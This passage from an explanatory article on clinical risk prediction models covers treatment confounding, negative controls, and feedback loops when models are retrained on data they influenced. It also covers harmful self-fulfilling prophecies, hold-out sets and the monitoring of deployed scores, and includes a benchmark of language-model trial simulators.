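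The error rates are usually unknown. Guerdan and colleagues estimate them from two pieces of outside information, such as the true overall rate of the outcome and a group of patients known to be at no risk, in whom any recorded event must be false. The method still needs exchangeability and assumes the error rates are the same for all patients on the same treatment.

In simulations with 60,000 people, they measured how often each method correctly predicted the true outcome without treatment:

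| Method | 40% missed, no false positives | 30% missed, 10% false positives | 20% missed, 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both problems | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| Has true outcomes, ignores treatment | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| Accounts for treatment only | 51% | 68% | 75% |
| Corrects both, estimated error rates | 69% | 66% | 67% |
| Corrects both, known error rates | 74% | 73% | 73% |

Correcting for both treatment and recording errors works well if the error rates are known. With estimated rates, it did worse in two of the three columns than ignoring the recording errors. The 75% in the last column makes the method that accounts only for treatment look better than it is, because errors that are equally common in both directions don't move a risk across the 50% cut-off used for the yes-or-no prediction. They do change the predicted risk itself. For example, with 20% errors in each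 direction, a true risk of 10% appears in the records as 26%.

### Four patients who stand in for 400

Boyer and colleagues warn that failures of positivity may be common in prediction data, because researchers often assemble a dataset for several purposes without asking who was eligible for treatment. A near-failure can be almost as damaging. Suppose doctors had given the drug to 396 of the 400 severe patients. Each of the four left untreated would count as 100 people. If none goes to hospital, the estimated untreated risk for the whole population is 6%. If one does, it is 16%, and if two do, it is 26%. The true risk is still 18%, which no combination of outcomes among these four patients would give.

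A common measure of the precision lost to uneven weights is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It was 426 for the 580 untreated people in the original example. Here, the 484 untreated people provide only about as much precision as 25 equally weighted people.

Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a cap of 20, the four severe patients stand for 80 people instead of 400. After the weights are rescaled, the estimate averages about 12%, because severe patients now make up too little of the weighted population.

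### Outcomes that the treatment cannot change

Disagreement between the weighting and outcome-model estimates, as in the MESA statin data, is a warning sign. Boyer and colleagues would lean towards weighting when more is known about how doctors chose treatment or when the outcome is very rare, and towards the outcome model when the causes of the outcome are well understood. The two estimates can agree and both be wrong if the records lack a confounder.

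A *negative control* can sometimes detect bias that both have missed. A negative control outcome is one that the treatment cannot affect but that shares its confounders with the outcome of interest. Any remaining link between the treatment and this outcome is a sign of bias. According to *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020), researchers have used many other names for the idea, including "falsification outcome".

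Flu vaccines are an example, because people who get vaccinated may be healthier or more careful than those who don't. In *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015) reviewed 23 observational studies of flu vaccines and judged 19 to be at high risk of bias. They compared estimates from inside and outside the flu season, since a vaccine should not appear to protect people when little flu is circulating.

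*Spotlight influenza*, a study of elderly people in Finland, used off-season hospital stays for acute respiratory infection to check for confounding. The researchers inferred confounding if vaccination was associated with these stays before adjustment. They considered remaining confounding unlikely if the 95% interval for the adjusted hazard ratio included 1 (no difference). That rule is too lenient when the interval is wide, because the interval can include both 1 and values that would indicate substantial bias.

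Timing can serve the same purpose. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a study of American veterans that could check for bias using covid infections in the first ten days after vaccination, before the vaccine could have taken effect. If a method finds that the vaccine protected people in those ten days, its estimates are biased.

Researchers can also replace the treatment with one that should not affect the outcome. Fluoroquinolone antibiotics might cause seizures, but so might the infections they treat. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* suggests looking at macrolides, which doctors prescribe for similar infections and which do not raise the risk of seizures. If seizures are also more common after macrolides, the infections are a likely reason. For a mother's exposure during pregnancy,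 *Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment* (2018) gives the father's exposure as a control.

A modeller could test the weights used in a model that predicts risk without statins by checking whether the weighted groups of statin users and non-users have the same rate of road accidents, which statins shouldn't affect. A difference would suggest that the groups still differ in some way the weights were meant to balance, such as how cautious people are. Finding the same rate would be weaker evidence that the weights are adequate, because a doctor's unrecorded worry about a patient's heart could influence who gets statins but may have nothing to do with road accidents.

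### Do trial simulators know what the drug does?

Some AI developers now offer models that simulate clinical trials. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, a test from November 2026, applies the idea of a negative control to the models themselves. Koyun took 7,207 trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov and extracted 9,996 comparisons between a treatment group and a comparison group. Each system had to predict the difference between the two groups, once with the full description of the trial and once with the treatment hidden. *Interventional skill* is the proportion of the error that disappears when the system learns what the treatment is:

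$$1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error with the treatment shown}}{\text{mean squared error with the treatment hidden}}$$

The main test used 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, from trials that posted results in 2023 or later. The two middle columns show how much error each system removed compared with predicting the average effect every time:

| System | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
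|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

All four systems beat the average, but this doesn't show that they predict treatment effects, because the registry-trained model did better without the treatment as an input. It had learned which kinds of trial tend to report large differences, from details such as the disease, the outcome measured and whether the comparison was with a placebo.

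Claude Sonnet 5, the largest of the Claude models tested, did use the treatment in its predictions. When Koyun swapped the two groups, the model's prediction changed sign in 86% of cases, compared with 7% for the registry-trained model. Naming an unrelated drug, such as an allergy pill in a heart trial, made its predictions worse than naming no drug. Its score of 0.20 is still well below 0.82, the highest score possible given chance variation in the trial results.

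The score probably understates the systems' knowledge of drugs, because the remaining text still gives clues to the hidden treatment. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the type of drug from that text 45% of the time, against 2% by chance. On the other hand, a trial's results may have been in a language model's training data. Koyun could examine this only for Llama, on 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended. Llama's skill on those comparisons was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to show whether memorization explains its score on the older trials.

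Claude Sonnet 5's 90% prediction intervals contained the trial's result only 70% of the time. If a modeller had no trial of a particular drug and used the model's predicted effect to calculate untreated risk, bounds based on these intervals would be too narrow.

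## What goes wrong when a model is retrained or judged on data it has influenced?

In most of the examples so far, doctors decided whom to treat without seeing the model's predictions. Once a hospital starts using a model, doctors base their treatment decisions partly on its predictions, and the hospital's new records show the results. Modellers often use those records to update the model or to check whether it still works.

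Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this situation its name. In *performative prediction*, publishing or using a prediction changes the outcome it is about. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and they judge the model by its average error on that distribution:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

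Here $Z$ is a person's characteristics and outcome, and $\ell$ measures the error of the prediction. This quantity is the *performative risk*, where "risk" means expected error, not a patient's chance of illness. Changing $\theta$ changes both the predictions and the data, so the model that best fits last year's records may fit next year's badly.

### Preventing the outcome or causing it

Some predictions are self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. A high score prompts a follow-up call or visit, which keeps the patient well and makes the prediction wrong. Other predictions are self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, her doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and she then dies as predicted.

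Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose an applicant would default with probability 10% at the ordinary rate, and the extra interest adds half of the bank's risk score to that probability. An initial score of 10% raises the risk to 15%. Retraining the model on the resulting defaults gives a score of 15%, which raises the risk to 17.5%, and further retraining moves the score towards 20%. At 20% the score is accurate, but half of the risk comes from the extra interest.

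### What the second model estimates

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied what happens when modellers repeatedly replace a self-defeating score. The modellers fit the first score to records from a time when no score was in use. They fit the second to records made while doctors could see the first, so it estimates people's risk given that doctors saw the first score and acted on it. But the hospital then shows doctors the second score instead of the first, so the second score's estimates no longer apply.

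Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination. A country vaccinates widely because the risk of flu is high, and a few years later the risk looks so low that vaccination seems unnecessary. Single risk factors can mislead in the same way. Suppose a score shows that a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. The next model is trained on data from patients who were on the drug in January and stayed out of hospital all year, so it underestimates the drug's danger.

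For people with characteristics $x$, let $\rho_e(x)$ be the score after $e$ retrainings, and let $h(z)$ be the risk these people have when doctors see a score of $z$. If each model estimates its target perfectly, then

$$\rho_0(x)=P(Y=1\mid x,\ \text{no score in use}),\qquad \rho_{e+1}(x)=h\big(\rho_e(x)\big)$$

A *fixed point* is a score $z^*$ with $h(z^*)=z^*$. If doctors see $z^*$, the resulting risk is also $z^*$, so retraining leaves the score unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

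In a hypothetical group of patients, the untreated risk is 40% and nobody received the treatment before the score existed, so the first score is 40%. Doctors might then respond in one of two ways. They might give care in proportion to the score, so that a score of $z$ cuts risk by a fraction $z$, to $h(z)=0.4(1-z)$. Or they might treat only patients with a score above 20%, which lowers those patients' risk to 10%.

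| Score | Care in proportion to the score | Treatment above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 24% | 10% |
| Third | 30.4% | 40% |
| Fourth | 27.8% | 10% |
| Fifth | 28.9% | 40% |
| In the long run | 28.6% | Alternates between 40% and 10% |

With proportional care, the scores settle at the solution of $z=0.4(1-z)$, which is 28.6%. With the threshold, no score matches the risk it leads to, because any score above 20% leads to a risk of 10% and any lower score leads to a risk of 40%. The patients get treatment in one round and lose it in the next, although their disease has not changed.

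### When do the scores settle?

Whether the scores converge depends on how sharply the risk responds to them. Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score brings more intervention and that intervention lowers risk, so $h$ slopes downwards. They also assume that $h$ is smooth, so it has exactly one fixed point. If the slope there is $-1$ or steeper, the scores tend towards an oscillation between two values and never converge, unless they start exactly at the fixed point. If the slope is shallower than $-1$ by some margin throughout a range that the scores never leave, they converge. In the proportional case the slope is $-0.4$, so each new score falls on the opposite side of the fixed point, 28.6%, at 40% of the previous distance.

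Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general condition, which also covers self-fulfilling predictions. Retraining converges if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the data shift when the model's parameters change, $\gamma$ is how strongly the error measure curves, and $\beta$ is how fast its slope can change. For squared error in the example, $\gamma/\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, so the condition holds.

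A treatment threshold falls outside Liley and colleagues' theorem because the risk jumps at 20% instead of changing smoothly. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar jump to show that retraining can fail, because the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Retraining can also fail to settle when the risk changes smoothly but too steeply with the score. In one of Liley and colleagues' examples, a patient's risk is 50% with no score in use, and the slope of the response at the fixed point is about $-1.05$. The successive scores are roughly 50%, 4%, 43%, 6% and 39%, and the swings get smaller but never disappear.

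Liley and colleagues assume that each model uses only the latest round of data, and they leave open what happens when data accumulate. In the threshold example, pooling the rounds doesn't help much. If each round has the same number of patients and the modeller averages all the rounds so far, the score soon stays between 20% and 25%, and the patients go untreated in every third round.

### Is a stable score a good one?

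A score that settles is at least accurate once its own effects are included, and Liley and colleagues point out that people will trust a model more if its predictions don't keep changing. But in the proportional example, patients whose doctors saw the first score of 40% had a risk of 24%. With the stable score, their risk is 28.6%, so nearly five more patients in every hundred have the bad outcome even though the score is now accurate.

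A score of 33.3% would have a lower average squared error than the stable score, 0.200 instead of 0.204. The higher score prompts more care, which lowers the risk to 26.7%, and rarer outcomes are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the model with the lowest performative risk lie close together under certain conditions. But both are optimal only in terms of prediction error, while a hospital normally wants fewer bad outcomes.

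The comparison above ignores the cost of extra care, so Liley and colleagues also compared scores that use the same amount of intervention. In their example with two kinds of patient, 42.8% have the bad outcome under the stable score. A score that directs all the intervention to the higher-risk kind reduces this to 42.3%. The difference is tiny, but it shows that retraining doesn't generally find the best use of limited resources.

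A modeller can avoid the loop by estimating the same quantity at each retraining. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that a model of what would happen with no score in use can stay the same under retraining, if the modeller can still recover that quantity from the new data. In the example, this model gives a score of 40% every time. That is a poor forecast, because only 24% of the patients go on to have the outcome, but a doctor deciding whom to treat needs the 40% figure.

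Retraining on recent outcomes is harmless if nobody acts on the score, for example if doctors only use it to tell patients what to expect. If the scores converge, retraining can also suit a forecaster who only wants to predict accurately what happens while the forecast is in use.

### A better model can look worse

Retraining can also lead a hospital to reject an improvement. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude first model that gives every patient one of two risks, 73% or 20%. Its predictions missed the true risk by 12.4 percentage points on average. A logistic regression would have missed by 5.6 points if nobody had intervened. But the simulated doctors acted on the crude model first. A logistic regression fitted to the resulting data missed the new risks by 19.7 points, so a hospital that compared this error with the crude model's 12.4 points would keep the crude model.

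A hospital can make the same mistake when it compares two finished models on patients who received an intervention. Suppose the intervention cuts risk from 40% to 10% in one group and leaves another group's risk unchanged at 30%. Among these patients, a model that ranks the second group higher looks better, although the first group has the higher untreated risk and is the only one that benefits.

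In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) worked out this bias for trials that assign the intervention at random. If researchers average the AUCs from the treated and untreated groups, the result depends partly on how the model's predictions are related to the intervention's effects. When the intervention prevents the outcome, giving high scores to the people who benefit most lowers a model's average AUC. Chen and colleagues note that outside trials, hospitals often give extra support by a fixed rule, such as a score above 10 on the LACE index of readmission risk, which violates positivity.

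### When a higher AUC means harm

The AUC can also rise because a model has harmed patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has serious side effects, so the hospital wants to reserve it for patients who will live long enough to make it worthwhile. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

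An invented example shows the effect on the AUC. Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive for six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, so 70 of the slow group still survive under the new policy, but only 30 of the fast group do. Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC rises to 0.70 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

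The reverse can happen with a successful model. Suppose that without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have a heart attack, which gives the model an AUC of 0.70. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, which prevents 20 heart attacks. The AUC falls to 0.60, and a hospital that monitors only the AUC might withdraw the model.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as *harmful* to a group of patients if the group has worse outcomes under the model's treatment policy than under the earlier one. They define it as *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A self-fulfilling model can be harmful or beneficial, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

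| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the last row and the heart drug in the first. These results don't depend on how well a model performed on the historical data, so a high AUC before deployment is no protection. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated outcomes for a range of plausible treatment effects, and some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC even among treatments that help on average. Doctors do withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare such patients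 treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

### When good calibration means no effect

Calibration gives a different warning. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumours would survive, and only 30% now do. In the heart example, it predicted a 40% risk and the recorded risk is now 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which was calibrated before deployment, and is still calibrated afterwards, has changed nothing. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be 1 if the earlier policy treated people with characteristic $x$ and 0 if it didn't, and let $\pi_f(x)$ be the same for the model's policy. The change in these people's recorded risk is

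$$\big(\pi_f(x)-\pi_0(x)\big)\,\big(P(Y_1=1\mid x)-P(Y_0=1\mid x)\big)$$

Calibration survives only if this is zero for everyone. Either the policy treats these people as before, or the treatment doesn't affect them.

If nothing else changed at the hospital, the gap between predicted and recorded risk also shows whether the model helped. But this compares outcomes before and after deployment, and van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other changes in care or in patients could produce the same gap.

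### How far do these results reach?

The radiotherapy example proves that harm and a rising AUC can occur together, but the table and the calibration theorem assume a much simpler setting than a real hospital. The model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. The earlier policy treated either everybody or nobody, the new one follows a strict threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same.

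If doctors had previously treated half of each group, the new policy would give treatment to some patients and take it away from others. The AUC could not then show whether the gains outweighed the losses. When a model uses more than one feature, two kinds of patient can have the same score. If a policy change lowers the risk for one kind and raises it by the same amount for the other, the model can remain calibrated even if both changes are large.

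So a hospital shouldn't use the table as a test for harm unless its situation is close to one of the four rows. The case against relying on accuracy alone doesn't depend on the table's assumptions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that monitoring guidance from American and European medicines regulators still focuses on predictive performance.

### Simulations from intensive care

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a self-fulfilling loop that could grow stronger with each update. A hospital offers ECMO, a heart-lung bypass, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital denies ECMO to patients like this one and they die, so the retrained model puts their chance of survival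 at 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital's records can't show this because these patients don't receive it.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated self-defeating predictions using real records from 130,000 patients. They trained a model to predict deaths after admission to intensive care at a Boston hospital. They then changed some of the recorded deaths to survivals, as if the model's warnings had saved those patients. Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, one retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, the proportion of survivors who triggered no alarm fell from 44% to 27%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as Liley and colleagues' recursion would suggest.

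The drop is surprisingly large for so few saved lives, and another assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to be at low risk, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a reassuring score. Far more patients survive intensive care than die there, so this 1% could add many deaths that the model cannot predict.

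Dropping the patients whose care the model had influenced, or adding a variable to mark them, did not restore the proportion of survivors who triggered no alarm. A model's influence can also worsen a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a successful warning system for kidney injury, which can lead to death, and found that a new model for predicting deaths performed worse. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, the new model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83.

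A model's measured accuracy can also fall without retraining. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated doctors responding to alerts from a published model of hospital patients. The measured AUC fell as the doctors intervened more often and more effectively, although the model's ability to predict what would have happened without intervention did not change. In a separate simulation, where the probability of intervention rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded share of alerts followed by the outcome understated the true share by about 65%. The outcomes of patients without an alert remained a fair check on the model, assuming it affects care only through its alerts.

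### What hospitals have observed

Real hospitals have reported falls in accuracy, but the cause is harder to identify. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review of models that predict this life-threatening response to infection, found that most studies of deployed models didn't report how accurate the models were in practice. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a small but statistically significant drop in AUC for a model that predicts death after surgery. The original model covered inpatients and outpatients, but the new test covered only inpatients, so a different mix of patients could explain the drop without any feedback.

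Outside events can also worsen a model's results. Vaid and colleagues mention a sepsis model that a hospital switched off after the covid-19 pandemic changed its patient population. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the poor results of a widely used commercial sepsis model in a 2021 test. The model may have worked badly in a new hospital, or doctors may have acted on its warnings and prevented some of the outcomes it predicted. To separate these explanations, a hospital needs a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors did not see the score.

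## How can a model already in use be validated?

Suppose a hospital gives a preventive drug to every patient with a risk score above 20%. It later wants to check whether patients who scored 30% would have had a 30% risk without the drug, but all of them were treated. Inverse probability weighting cannot estimate that risk because there are no untreated patients with similar scores to weight, and ten more years of records under the same policy would not add any.

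Doctors sometimes depart from a score, and their reasons for doing so can bias its validation. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 30%. Doctors treat 90 and leave ten untreated because they look unusually well, and one of the ten has the outcome. If the hospital counts each of the ten as ten people to represent all 100, it will conclude that the risk without treatment is 10% and that the score is three times too high, even if the score is right. To correct this, the hospital needs a record of which patients looked well and a few untreated patients who looked ill.

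Liley and colleagues point out that once every doctor sees the score, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A hospital can avoid this problem by hiding the score for some patients.

### Hiding the score at random

A hold-out set is a group of patients, preferably a random sample, whose doctors do not see the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposed it mainly as a way to retrain a model on outcomes it has not influenced. The hospital can also use these patients to test the current score, by comparing its predictions with their outcomes before using those outcomes to fit the next version.

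A hold-out set shows the risk under usual care without the score. If doctors treat some of these patients anyway, this differs from the untreated risk, and the hospital still needs weights to estimate the latter. But positivity is more likely to hold, because doctors are not under pressure to treat everyone above a threshold score. Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace a hold-out set, because their doctors saw the score before deciding not to treat them.

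Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues chose the size of the set by minimising the total cost

$$\ell(n)=k_1\,n+k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where $N$ is the number of patients, $n$ the number in the hold-out set, $k_1$ the average cost per patient without a score, and $k_2(n)$ the average cost with a score trained on $n$ patients. The cost can be a count of bad outcomes. Each extra held-out patient loses the benefit of the score but makes it slightly more accurate for everyone else. The best size is where the loss equals the gain.

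Their example was ASPRE, a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries slight risks, so doctors give it only to some women. The researchers assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year, a new version of the score every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women with the highest scores. They didn't have the original data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size. The best hold-out set contained 10,271 of the 400,000 women, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia overall. A second method gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the exact size hardly matters near the optimum. They advise erring on the large side, because the expected number of cases can rise faster when the set is too small.

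The paper's two estimates of the pre-eclampsia rate without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%, imply that hiding the score would cause about 17 to 32 extra cases among the held-out women. (The paper's text puts the risk with aspirin at 63% of the risk without it, but its calculation uses 37%. If 63% is right, hiding the score would cause fewer extra cases.) In return, the hospital could estimate the O/E ratio to within about 13% from the roughly 230 cases in the held-out set.

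Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also proved that, with a hold-out set and suitably frequent updates, the total loss from imperfect scores can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the number of patients. At that rate, eight times as many patients means only four times the loss. If the hospital never updates the score, or retrains it on patients whose doctors saw it, the loss grows at least in proportion to $N$. The same is true of any other method that remains somewhat biased however much data it has. It seems likely that every alternative to a hold-out set has such a bias where nobody records what doctors did in response to the score, and less likely where the records are good.

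Hiding the score may also not remove its influence. Doctors who have used a score for years may learn which patients it flags and treat similar patients the same way. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to held-out patients, which works if those doctors have not already learned which patients the score flags.

### Is it ethical to withhold a useful score?

Doctors can usually defend a randomised trial by saying that nobody knows which treatment is better (clinical equipoise). Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that this defence fails for a score that has already proved useful. They argue that patients cannot all have an accurate score indefinitely, because without a hold-out set the score may get worse for everyone, including high-risk people it wrongly labels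 as safe.

They compare three ways of choosing the set. A simple random sample represents the population best, but only if the hospital does not ask for consent, because the people who agree will differ from those who refuse. Relying on volunteers respects patients' choices but introduces this bias. Randomly choosing whole hospitals or districts gives neighbours the same care, but care then depends on where a patient lives, and a few districts may not represent the country.

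Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out set could be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates a person's risk of emergency admission over the next year, because general practitioners have time to act and many other sources of information. The researchers reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that updates hospital patients' sepsis risk every 15 minutes, because a missed warning could be fatal.

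But this objection assumes that the sepsis alerts help patients. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent test found that the Epic model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. If such alerts do not help patients, hiding them does no harm, and the hospital needs a comparison group to find out whether they help. The best time to create one is when a score is first introduced, because the score's benefit is still uncertain.

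### Watching patients who received standard care

A hospital that will not hide its score can still monitor the model using data from patients who received only standard care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid.

Suppose a score correctly gives 500 patients a 10% risk and another 500 a 30% risk. Doctors treat only high scorers, and choose among them at random. The hospital checks the score on the patients left untreated:

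| High scorers treated | Risk at a score of 10% | Risk at a score of 30% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 0.66 |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 0.62 |
| 98% | 10% | 30% | 0.52 |

The AUC falls because few high scorers remain in the data, although the score itself is no worse. Calibration does not change because it is a *conditional* measure, which compares outcomes among people with the same score. The number of them who went untreated affects only the precision of the estimate, which is much lower with ten patients than with 500.

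The proportion treated can easily change as doctors gain or lose trust in a model. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Feng and colleagues cite research in which its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often, and how they responded depended on their earlier experience with the alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes interviews with 20 clinicians at one hospital. When the interviews began, TREWS had been running for 11 months in the emergency department but only six on the other wards, so staff had different amounts of experience with it. A propensity model fitted to the early months could give the wrong weights later, even if the patients and the accuracy of the alerts had not changed.

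Monitoring calibration avoids estimating these weights, but requires one of two assumptions. The simpler one is that patients with the same score are exchangeable. If doctors also respond to a recorded characteristic such as age, the hospital can check calibration separately by age and assume instead that patients with the same score and age are exchangeable.

The alternative is *time-constant selection bias*, which allows doctors to act on unrecorded signs as long as the resulting bias stays the same:

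$$P(Y_0=1\mid \hat f=q)-P(Y_0=1\mid \hat f=q,\,A=0)=h(q)$$

Here $\hat f$ is the score, $q$ is one of its values, and $h(q)$ does not change over time. Suppose untreated patients with a score of 30% have always had a 20% risk, because doctors treat the patients who look worst. If the risk among the untreated rises to 28%, the average risk without treatment among all patients with that score has also risen by eight percentage points. The hospital can detect this change without knowing whether 30% was originally correct.

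To separate a real change from chance, Feng and colleagues use a control chart, a tool from industrial quality control. In its simplest form, the chart tracks

$$C(t)=\max_{s\le t}\left|\sum_{i=s}^{t}(Y_i-p_i)\right|$$

where $Y_i$ is the outcome of the $i$th untreated patient and $p_i$ is the risk expected before any change. The hospital can estimate $p_i$ from an initial group of untreated patients. If the risk rises from 10% to 20%, the sum grows by about one for every ten patients. Taking the maximum over all starting points $s$ allows for not knowing when the change began. The hospital raises an alarm when $C(t)$ passes a limit, which it finds by simulating outcomes for the same patients as if nothing had changed.

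Feng and colleagues tried this on the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. Monitoring began in December 2019, with the limit set to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change had started in May. When they instead retrained the model after every ten patients, using separate patients for retraining and monitoring, they detected no change in calibration.

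The alarm does not prove that the model got worse. Feng and colleagues assumed exchangeability given the score, but this was a retrospective exercise, and anaesthetists may have chosen drugs for reasons outside the model. The department also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs during this period. This could have changed which patients remained untreated, and therefore the average risk in that group, even if the model was as accurate as before.

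Doctors' trust in a model can also delay the detection of a real problem. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, when doctors treated nearly everyone above a 50% risk and the change mainly affected high-risk patients, the alarm came much later because few of those patients remained to be monitored. Trust made little difference when the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally.

The choice of measure matters too. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, where doctors can respond by booking a follow-up appointment. If they mostly book one for flagged patients, the recorded proportion of flagged patients who return will understate their risk without the appointment. The hospital could monitor a corrected proportion, which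 is easy to interpret. Checking for any subgroup with overconfident predictions can detect problems sooner, but an alarm might come from a very small subgroup or from a flaw the model had from the start. Feng and colleagues also warn of circular outcomes. If emergency doctors readmit a patient partly because the model flagged her, the prediction will look correct whether or not she needed to return.

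### Comparing patients near the threshold

When a risk score alone determines who gets a drug, a *regression discontinuity* design can estimate the drug's effect at the treatment threshold by comparing outcomes just below and just above it. If the threshold is 20%, patients at 19.9% and 20.1% are nearly alike, but only the latter get the drug. Outcomes in the untreated patients just below the threshold also show whether the score is accurate there. But the comparison provides no information about patients far from the threshold, such as those with a score of 60%.

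The method becomes harder when a hospital updates its model or threshold, because earlier patients' outcomes then influence who gets treatment later. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) address this by calculating each patient's score under every version of the model, relative to the threshold then in use, and comparing treated and untreated patients with similar sets of scores. A changing threshold can even help, because it provides outcomes with and without treatment for similar patients. If the threshold rises from 10% to 15%, for example, patients scoring 12% are treated before the change but not after it.

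In one simulation, a clinic referred patients to a heart disease prevention programme and kept referrals at 30% by raising the threshold from 10% to about 18%. Using 3,000 patients, the method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the final threshold, close to the true 24.7. The method was less accurate in an example where the clinic recalibrated the model. It estimated an effect on cardiovascular events of 13.2 points (95% interval 3.9 to 22.5), when the true effect was 9.0.

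The design fails if doctors adjust a patient's data to get her over the threshold. It also generally needs more patients than a randomised trial, because only those near the threshold contribute much. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues also assume that the mix of patients and their responses to treatment stay the same over time, but hospitals often update models because these things have changed. If the treated patients at 12% all came from 2024 and the untreated ones from 2026, any other change in care between those years could look like an effect of the treatment.

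### Do the predictions change outcomes at all?

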